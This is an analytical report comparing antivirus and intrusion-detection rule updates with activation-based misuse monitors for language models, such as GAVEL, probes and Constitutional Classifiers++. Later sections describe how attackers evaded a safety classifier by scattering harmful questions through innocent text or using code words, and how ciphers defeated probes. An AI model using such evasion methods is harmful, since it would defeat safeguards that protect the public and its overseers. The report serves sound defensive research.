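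CrowdStrike's failure of 19 July 2024 was a software fault, not a false positive. The company had sent new detection content to Falcon, its security software for business computers, to catch attacks that misuse a Windows mechanism for exchanging data between programs. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for this type of content had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier content accepted anything in the last field, so the software had never read a value for it. One of the new items required a particular value there, and the software tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows.

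A checking program had examined the new content before release. It also assumed that there would be 21 values, so it found nothing wrong.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed millions of Windows devices, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. The outage took down a system used by more than half of general practices in the UK, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Ten days later, about 99 percent of Windows installations of CrowdStrike's Falcon software were back online.

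According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its software first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content did not go through these stages because it was meant for quick response. After the faulty update, CrowdStrike began releasing content in stages too, gave customers control over when they received it, and started testing every field with a specific value. It also made the software check how many values it had before reading them.

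### What staged release can catch

In a staged release, the supplier sends the update to a small group first and checks for problems before sending it further. This would have worked well for CrowdStrike, because a crash is obvious within minutes. It would have caught McAfee's error only if the first group included computers with the affected version of Windows XP. Staging would not have helped SpamAssassin, whose rule worked correctly for years before it failed everywhere on the same day. A test email dated 2010 would have exposed the error.

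Waiting also has a cost, since everyone outside the first group goes without the new rule. Let *q* be the chance that an update is faulty, *D* the damage a faulty update does to one site, *w* a site's expected loss for each day without the new rule, and *T* the waiting time in days. If the first group reveals every fault, waiting is worthwhile for the other sites when

$$q\,D > w\,T.$$

Suppose that 1 update in 1,000 is faulty and that a faulty update does a site as much harm as 500 days without the new rule. Waiting up to half a day is then worthwhile. A threat that spreads within hours increases the harm from each day without the rule (*w*), so the supplier can justify only a shorter wait. A faulty rule that only records alerts does little damage (a small *D*), so it needs less caution than one that deletes files or stops a conversation.

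### Automatic rule writing in GAVEL

Rozenfeld and colleagues released a rule-writing tool that runs on language models. A chat agent first prompts the rule writer to describe the misuse, including how the user and the assistant talk and which safety limits are at risk. The tool then proposes a formula, using existing cognitive elements where it can, and writes example sentences for any new ones. Another language model checks the results. In parallel, the tool produces artificial conversations for testing the rule.

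In the tests on three outside datasets, the tool had only the datasets' descriptions to work from.

| Misuse | Dataset | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing guidance | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 |
| Political risk | ReasoningShield | 0.97 |
| Racist content | ToxiGen | 0.91 |
| Homophobic content | ToxiGen | 0.98 |

These are good detection rates for rules that nobody adjusted by hand. But without false positive rates, they don't show that the rules are safe to install, since a rule that fired on every conversation would score 1.00.

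In one respect, writing activation rules may be easier to automate than writing rules for software flaws. Encore needed exploit code because public descriptions left out nearly all the details that its rules had to match. GAVEL's elements describe meaning, so a description of the misuse may be enough to write a rule.

Automation would affect the stages of update lag very differently. The following is an inference, since nobody has timed them for an activation library.

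| Stage | What the tool could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Nothing | Finding new misuse and describing it |
| Writing | Draft formulas, elements and sentences | Having a person review the draft |
| Testing | Supply artificial conversations | Testing on each model with real traffic |
| Publishing | Nothing | Library review and any paid head start |
| Installing | Reuse existing elements where possible | Retraining for new elements and setting thresholds |

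Suppose noticing a new threat takes 60 days, writing a rule takes 5, testing and reviewing it takes 10, and installing it takes 15. If the tool cuts writing to an hour, the total falls from 90 days to about 85. The saving would be a larger share of the total if the threat were noticed quickly, as WannaCry was.

New misuse of language models may take longer to notice than new malware. Malware leaves a file on the victim's computer, which the victim can send to an antivirus company. Someone who loses money to a scam has only the messages and usually can't tell which model wrote them, if any did. The model's provider has the conversation but may never hear from the victim. The benchmark tests skipped the slowest stage, because other researchers had already found the misuse, named it and collected examples.

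Because the tool works from descriptions, a provider that discovered a new scam could warn library members without publishing anyone's private conversation. Researchers who find a new kind of misuse could also tell members before publishing it, as Microsoft does with its patches, so that members have time to retrain.

Automatic testing has a weakness like CrowdStrike's. If similar language models write the rule, write its tests and judge the results, all three steps may contain the same mistake about what the misuse looks like. For example, if the rule and tests covered only romance scams that ask for gift cards, the rule could pass and still miss requests for cryptocurrency. Testing the rule on conversations from another source would be a better check.

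### How a bad activation rule would spread

An error in a formula could spread as quickly as McAfee's signature file. If a contributor misplaced the brackets in GAVEL's phishing rule, c8 AND (c2 OR c6 OR c20), it could become

$$(c_8 \land c_2) \lor c_6 \lor c_{20},$$

which fires whenever personal information comes up. The elements already exist, so no owner would have to retrain anything. Every service that accepted updates automatically could start interrupting customers who gave their own address.

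A new element would spread more slowly because owners would retrain their classifiers at different times, and some might notice a fault while setting thresholds. The delay offers some protection, but it is a poor substitute for staged release because nobody would choose which owners retrained first or make sure that they reported problems to the others. Owners would also have good reason to automate retraining to get useful rules sooner, which would remove most of the protection.

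Local retraining would slow the spread of a bad rule between companies but not within one. A single hosted model may serve millions of people, and the new detector would apply to all of them as soon as the provider switched it on. The provider could instead start with 1 percent of conversations and record the detector's alerts without acting on them. Rare misfires would still take thousands of conversations to show up, and someone would have to read the alerts to tell which were false.

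An owner could learn much of this before releasing a formula over existing elements. If the owner had stored one bit for each of the 23 elements in each past conversation, recording whether the element appeared, a million conversations would take less than 3 megabytes. When the window covers the whole conversation and the formula contains no NOT, the rule would have fired at some point in a conversation exactly when the formula is true of that conversation's stored bits. The owner could therefore count in seconds how many past conversations a new formula would have flagged, and the misplaced brackets would be obvious.

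Activation libraries could suffer a fault like CrowdStrike's. Suppose a new shared rule refers to a 24th element, but an owner's classifier still has 23 outputs because the owner hasn't retrained it. The software might crash when it looked for the missing output. Or it might treat the element as absent, which could be worse because nobody would notice. A rule that required the element would never fire, and an exclusion that depended on it would never apply. Software that loads shared rules should reject any rule that refers to an element the local classifier lacks.

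A faulty update should be easier to repair than McAfee's was in 2010, when customers had to visit each broken computer, because a provider can switch off a rule on its own servers. It can restore an earlier classifier just as easily if it has kept a copy along with the thresholds. Otherwise it would have to retrain on the old sentences and do without the affected rules until it finished.

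## What anomaly and behavioural detection added to signatures

Nobody can write a rule for a threat nobody has noticed, and quiet threats can go unnoticed for years. In principle, anomaly detection avoids this wait. The defender records normal activity and investigates departures from it, so an attack can raise an alert the first time anyone uses it. Behavioural detection still needs a description of the attack, but it describes what a program does, whatever its code looks like. Both ideas are decades old, and defenders mostly use them alongside signatures.

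### A profile of normal activity

Denning set out the approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Her hypothesis was that people who exploit a weakness in a system have to use the system abnormally. The detector therefore keeps a profile of each user or program, such as the number of failed logins in an hour, and compares new activity with it. In one of her statistical models, a value *x* is abnormal if it lies more than *d* standard deviations from the mean of past values:

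$$|x - \mu| > d\,\sigma$$

Whatever the shape of the distribution, at most $1/d^2$ of normal values can fall outside this range, or 6.25 percent for *d* = 4. This is a weak guarantee. On the network Axelsson imagined, with a million records a day, it would allow up to 62,500 false alarms daily, although most real distributions would produce far fewer.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built profiles of programs instead of users. A program can do little damage without making system calls, the requests by which it asks the operating system to open a file, reserve memory and so on. In their example, a program's normal run consists of eight calls:

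```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close
```

A detector that looks three calls ahead learns which calls may follow which.

| Call | Next call | Two calls later | Three calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | `read`, `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `mmap`, `close` |
| `read` | `mmap` | `mmap` | `open` |
| `mmap` | `mmap`, `open`, `close` | `open`, `getrlimit` | `getrlimit`, `mmap` |
| `getrlimit` | `mmap` | `close` | |

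Suppose that a later run has `open` in fourth place instead of `mmap`. Four pairs of calls no longer match the profile. For instance, `open` now comes two calls after `read`, where the detector has only ever seen `mmap`. A run of *L* calls with a look-ahead of *k* contains

$$k\left(L - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)$$

pairs, or 18 here, so the mismatch rate is 22 percent. The operator decides how high the rate may go before the alarm sounds.

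The real profiles were surprisingly small. The mail program sendmail made more than 1.5 million calls while handling 112 test messages, but its profile had only about 1,500 entries. Compared with that profile, about 9 percent of the sequences from a tool that lists files were abnormal, as were 32 percent of those from a tool that transfers files. The method also detected several known attacks on sendmail and a printing program.

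The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because the researchers kept adding mismatches from normal messages to the profile. They also ignored what each call referred to, so opening the password file looked the same as opening a letter. Each profile applied to one version of the software, set up and used in one way. A routine update could make normal behaviour look abnormal, much as a new model can disrupt GAVEL's classifier.

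### Why so few anomaly detectors left the laboratory

By 2010 researchers had published a great many anomaly detectors, and few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson tried to explain this in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning, they argued, is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that don't. They also listed difficulties particular to intrusion detection:

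- Errors are expensive, because false alarms use up analysts' time and a single miss can be a disaster.
- The detector reports that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack.
- Normal traffic varies so much that a stable picture of it is hard to learn.
- Realistic test data is scarce, so good laboratory results can mislead.

Recent evidence supports most of this. Long and Evans cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues showing that evaluations of learned detectors often don't reflect the constraints real companies face. The detectors with good published results since 2010 also fit the argument, because most of them learned from examples of both attacks and normal traffic, which makes them classifiers rather than anomaly detectors.

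SnortML, a neural network that Cisco added to Snort in March 2024, is one of them. *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine* (Stultz, 2024) describes how it works. Snort extracts the parameters from a web request and passes them to the network, which returns the probability that they contain an exploit. If the probability is high enough, Snort raises an alert or blocks the request. The first version looked for SQL injection, and Cisco later added command injection and cross-site scripting, two other attacks that hide instructions in web input.

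Anomaly and behavioural detection was added because signature updates lag behind new exploits. According to Stack Overflow's *When the sensor starts thinking* (2026), researchers can take days or weeks to capture a new exploit, write a rule and ship it. Cisco hoped that a neural network trained on many SQL injections would recognise a new one before a rule for it was available.

Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper* (2024) reports tests on three large collections of mostly harmless web requests.

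| Source of the requests | Requests | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 websites | 14,148 | 52 | 1 in 272 |
| Top 5,000 websites | 279,271 | 35 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 9,836,863 | 243 | 1 in 40,500 |

SnortML's precision on Common Crawl was excellent, with 220 of its 463 alerts correct (48 percent) even though only about 1 request in 45,000 was malicious. But its false positive rate was almost 30 times higher on the top 1,000 websites than on the top 5,000, the kind of variation Sommer and Paxson warned about. Cisco also lists no missed attacks in Common Crawl, without explaining who checked the 9.8 million requests that raised no alert. In a separate test SnortML caught 539 of 540 artificial attacks, but Snort already had a handwritten signature for every one of them, so the test shows that the network can match existing rules but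 doesn't measure how many new exploits it would catch.

### Signatures as one layer

Forrest and colleagues noted in 1996 that many systems combined signatures with anomaly detection. Thirty years later, Long and Evans still describe rule-based systems as dominant in practice. This record doesn't support the common story that machine learning replaced signatures because they couldn't keep up with new attacks.

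SnortML runs alongside Snort's signatures. According to Cisco's *SnortML*, a guide for administrators, its alerts appear under an ordinary rule number, 411:1, and the rule is on by default only in the "Maximum Detection" policy. Cisco distributes new versions of the neural network in software updates, and the guide warns that new vulnerabilities can require either new signatures or an updated network. SnortML reduces update lag for variants of familiar attacks but still depends on updates for other attacks.

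In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues asked 18 security practitioners why they keep rules. Ten used both rules and machine learning, four only rules and four only machine learning. One researcher estimated that rules provide over 90 percent of detection in industry, with learned models covering the rest. Participants valued machine learning for subtle patterns that nobody could write down, but disliked its false positives. They said they would abandon a tool over these but not over missed attacks, because every tool misses something and another might catch it.

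Rules were also quicker to fix. An engineer can add a clause to a rule the same day, whereas a learned model has to be retrained on examples of the mistake. A manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine light" because the operator learns that something is wrong and must then find out what.

The participants did not always find rules easy to understand, though. The same manager said that when a rule fires, his staff often have to find whoever wrote it and ask what it means. He also estimated that even his best people's signatures lasted only 30 to 90 days, and that a learned model might last three to six months. Eighteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are, and they don't cover recent language models because they took place in 2021 and 2022. But the complaint about unfamiliar rules applies directly to shared libraries, where most users did not write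 the rules they run.

### Watching what programs do

Behavioural detection developed on endpoints, the individual computers and servers in an organisation. The software records which programs start other programs, what files they change, and where they connect. A rule might match a word processor that starts PowerShell, which then downloads and runs a file. Endpoint detection and response products, such as CrowdStrike's Falcon, are based on the same idea.

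Attackers gave defenders two reasons to adopt behavioural detection. They could disguise a malicious file in many ways, but ransomware still had to encrypt the victim's documents. They also increasingly used tools already on the computer, such as `certutil`, so there might be no malicious file for a scanner to match. Legitimate software often behaves the same way, so a match on behaviour can be ambiguous. That ambiguity was probably more tolerable when the records went to analysts, who could look at what happened before and after an event, than when a program had to block or allow the event automatically.

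Endpoint detection became another layer. Cisco recommends it for exploits that get past both Snort's signatures and SnortML, reasoning that it works substantially differently.

### Do activation rules start where signatures ended up?

GAVEL's elements describe behaviour, such as threatening someone, building trust and asking for a payment. Security rules took decades to move from byte patterns to descriptions of this kind, so activation rules arguably start from a more advanced point. They may still need many exclusions, because most Sigma rules also describe behaviour, and their maintainers have added exclusions about five times as often as they removed them.

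Many Sigma rules detect a behaviour by matching the text of a command, which explains why Uetz and colleagues could evade so many of them with superficial changes. An activation rule depends much less on exact wording, so it should miss fewer such variants. In this respect it may be closer to behavioural detection than a Sigma rule is.

But Sigma's exclusions usually cover legitimate activity that matches the rule, such as upgrades that remove Defender's tasks. Legitimate newsletters can match the phishing rule in the same way, and owners will still want to exclude them. The history therefore suggests that activation rules will miss fewer variants than signatures do but need about as many exclusions.

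### Broad probes and the problem of context

The simplest alternative to a rule is a single probe trained on harmful and harmless text. It needs no vocabulary of elements or formulas, and it may detect misuse that nobody has described if the activations resemble those in its training data. Rozenfeld and colleagues criticise such probes for poor precision, and a study published after GAVEL supports this criticism.

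*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested activation probes on three families of models with seven to eight billion parameters. The probes blocked 95.5 to 97.7 percent of successful attacks, but also 59.6 to 68.4 percent of the prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Their AUROC was at least 0.996 when harmful and harmless texts came from different sources, but between 0.590 and 0.690, not far above chance, on pairs of similar-looking requests in which one was harmful and the other harmless. The probes had mostly learned which subjects are risky. *The Entanglement Wall* concludes that they work as broad risk detectors but can't account for context on their own.

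Google's *AASE* (2026) tries to solve this with training pairs that differ in safety but share a topic and style. It uses separate probes for harmful content, actions an AI agent takes because of planted instructions, and breaches of a company's own policies. A probe adds only 0.002 milliseconds to the model's existing work. A complete check takes 19 to 92 milliseconds, depending on the model, compared with 306 for the text classifier Llama Guard 3.

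The error rates are harder to interpret. *AASE* reports that its probes caught 88 percent of harmful cases and Llama Guard 3 caught 50 percent, but the comparison means little without each detector's false positive rate at the same setting. For planted instructions, the probes caught all 262 test cases on all seven models, with AUROCs from 0.88 to 1.00. These two figures together imply a minimum number of false alarms. If a threshold lies below every harmful score, the only harmless cases that can outrank a harmful one are those above the threshold, so

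$$\text{FPR} \ge 1 - \text{AUROC}.$$

If both figures come from the same test, the weakest model's probe must have fired on at least 12 percent of harmless cases to catch every attack.

*The Entanglement Wall* also trained classifiers on matched pairs, and they did worse on kinds of harm missing from their training data. In a separate test on XSTest, with the threshold set to catch 95 percent of harmful requests in the original data, the classifiers wrongly blocked 79.6 to 100 percent of the prompts. Training on pairs may therefore prepare a probe only for the distinctions its trainers thought of. The two studies used different models and data, so it would be worth comparing their training methods directly.

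### Detectors of unusual activations

The closest equivalent of Denning's profile would learn what a model's activations look like in ordinary use and flag text that falls far outside that range. With a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the activations vary together, the usual measure of distance is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

With a single activation, this reduces to Denning's count of standard deviations from the mean.

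Such a detector needs no examples of misuse, so it is the only option here designed to catch misuse that nobody foresaw. Judging from the security record, it would struggle to distinguish harmful conversations from unusual ones. A phishing email consists of ordinary business prose, so its activations could fall well within the normal range, while those from the first customer to write in Welsh might fall far outside it. If the training traffic already contained scams, the detector would learn to treat them as normal. The operator would also learn from an alert only that a conversation was unusual.

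### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers protect Claude against attempts to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that uses little compute screens first. Because it will raise false alarms, a better detector makes the final decision. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the developers write a "constitution" that defines harmful and permitted content, and use it to generate training examples. The first version, which checked prompts and replies separately, added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

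Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around that version. Attackers scattered a harmful question through innocent material and had the model reassemble it, or they had the model answer in code words that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the reply. The new system reads each reply together with its prompt, in three steps:

1. A linear probe scores every token using activations from all the model's layers. A running average keeps one odd token from triggering it.
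2. If the average passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

The table compares this design with the team's earlier ones. An attack is a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

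| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest result is the saving in computation, since the probe passed only about 5.5 percent of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. The gain in security is less certain than the last column suggests. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about four vulnerabilities on average, but would yield one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. Better evidence is that nobody found an attack on the newest system that worked on all eight questions. Four such attacks were found on the oldest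 system, after 27 hours of effort on average.

The team measured refusals by running the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month without acting on its decisions. Sommer and Paxson's complaint about unrealistic test data no longer applies to a provider that can do this. But the 0.05 percent refusal rate counts correct and mistaken refusals together. In a million exchanges, the probe would send 55,000 on and the system would refuse 500. If 100 of the million were harmful, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct.

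Google DeepMind's work on Gemini probes led to a similar arrangement, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes that the two companies reached it independently. Their reasoning also agrees with *Activation Monitoring*, since the errors of Anthropic's probe and text classifier were more independent of each other than those of two text classifiers.

### Probes that read a reply as it appears

A probe that can stop a reply midway has to judge it before seeing the end. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that such probes often rely on a few high-scoring words. A biologist's harmless question can then raise an alarm because it names a pathogen.

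Their remedy trains the probe to classify the whole exchange by averaging its scores over windows of 16 tokens and taking the mean of the eight highest averages. A penalty during training also discourages isolated spikes in harmless text. One very high-scoring word could still supply all eight averages, because a new window begins at every token and the word falls within 16 of them.

The method still raised the true positive rate by 35.55 percent over a strong earlier probe at a fixed false positive rate of 1 percent, even though the earlier probe's AUROC was already 0.974. The new probe has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 90 million for a fine-tuned text classifier. It did better than the classifier on chemistry, about equally well on biology, and worse on general high-stakes conversations. He and colleagues acknowledge that long professional discussions full of technical terms still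 cause false alarms, and that they did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

Two of their findings matter for GAVEL. First, the best activations to read depended on the subject. Attention outputs worked best for biology on two of three models, but MLP activations worked best for chemistry on all three. GAVEL reads attention outputs for every element, which may suit some elements badly as a library grows. Second, probes could barely detect harmful requests written in a cipher the model had not learned. After fine-tuning taught the model the cipher, the old probe detected them with an AUROC of up to 0.9885, without retraining. A new disguise for a familiar harm is therefore much less of a problem than a new kind of harm.

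### Unforeseen misuse and the explanation of an alert

| Monitor | Misuse that nobody foresaw | What an alert tells the operator |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Missed, unless it happens to satisfy an existing formula | Which elements appeared, and on which tokens |
| Broad misuse probe | Caught if its activations resemble the training examples | A score |
| *AASE* | The same, within the tasks its probes cover | Which probe fired, and its score |
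| Detector of unusual activations | Caught if it looks unusual, along with harmless novelties | How unusual the text was |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Caught if it resembles the weapons-related training examples | A combined score |

The entries for unforeseen misuse are inferences from each design. None of these studies tested whether a monitor, once released, caught a kind of misuse that its developers had not imagined.

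GAVEL gives the fullest explanation, but its advantage over Anthropic's system is greater after an alert than before one. Like GAVEL's rules, the constitution in Anthropic's system is readable text, which a developer uses to generate examples and train a detector. Companies could share and amend constitutions much as Rozenfeld and colleagues want them to share rules. After an alert, the detector's score can't show which clause of the constitution the exchange broke, whereas GAVEL can list the elements that made its formula true.

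The two approaches could also work together. Anthropic's probe passes 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, and GAVEL fired on between 0.8 and 8.8 percent of ordinary conversations. Rates like GAVEL's would be too high if every alert stopped a reply, but they are normal for a first stage. The second stage could receive the names of the elements, so that it could check whether a message asking people to click a link comes from a thief or a shop. Nobody has published a test of this combination.
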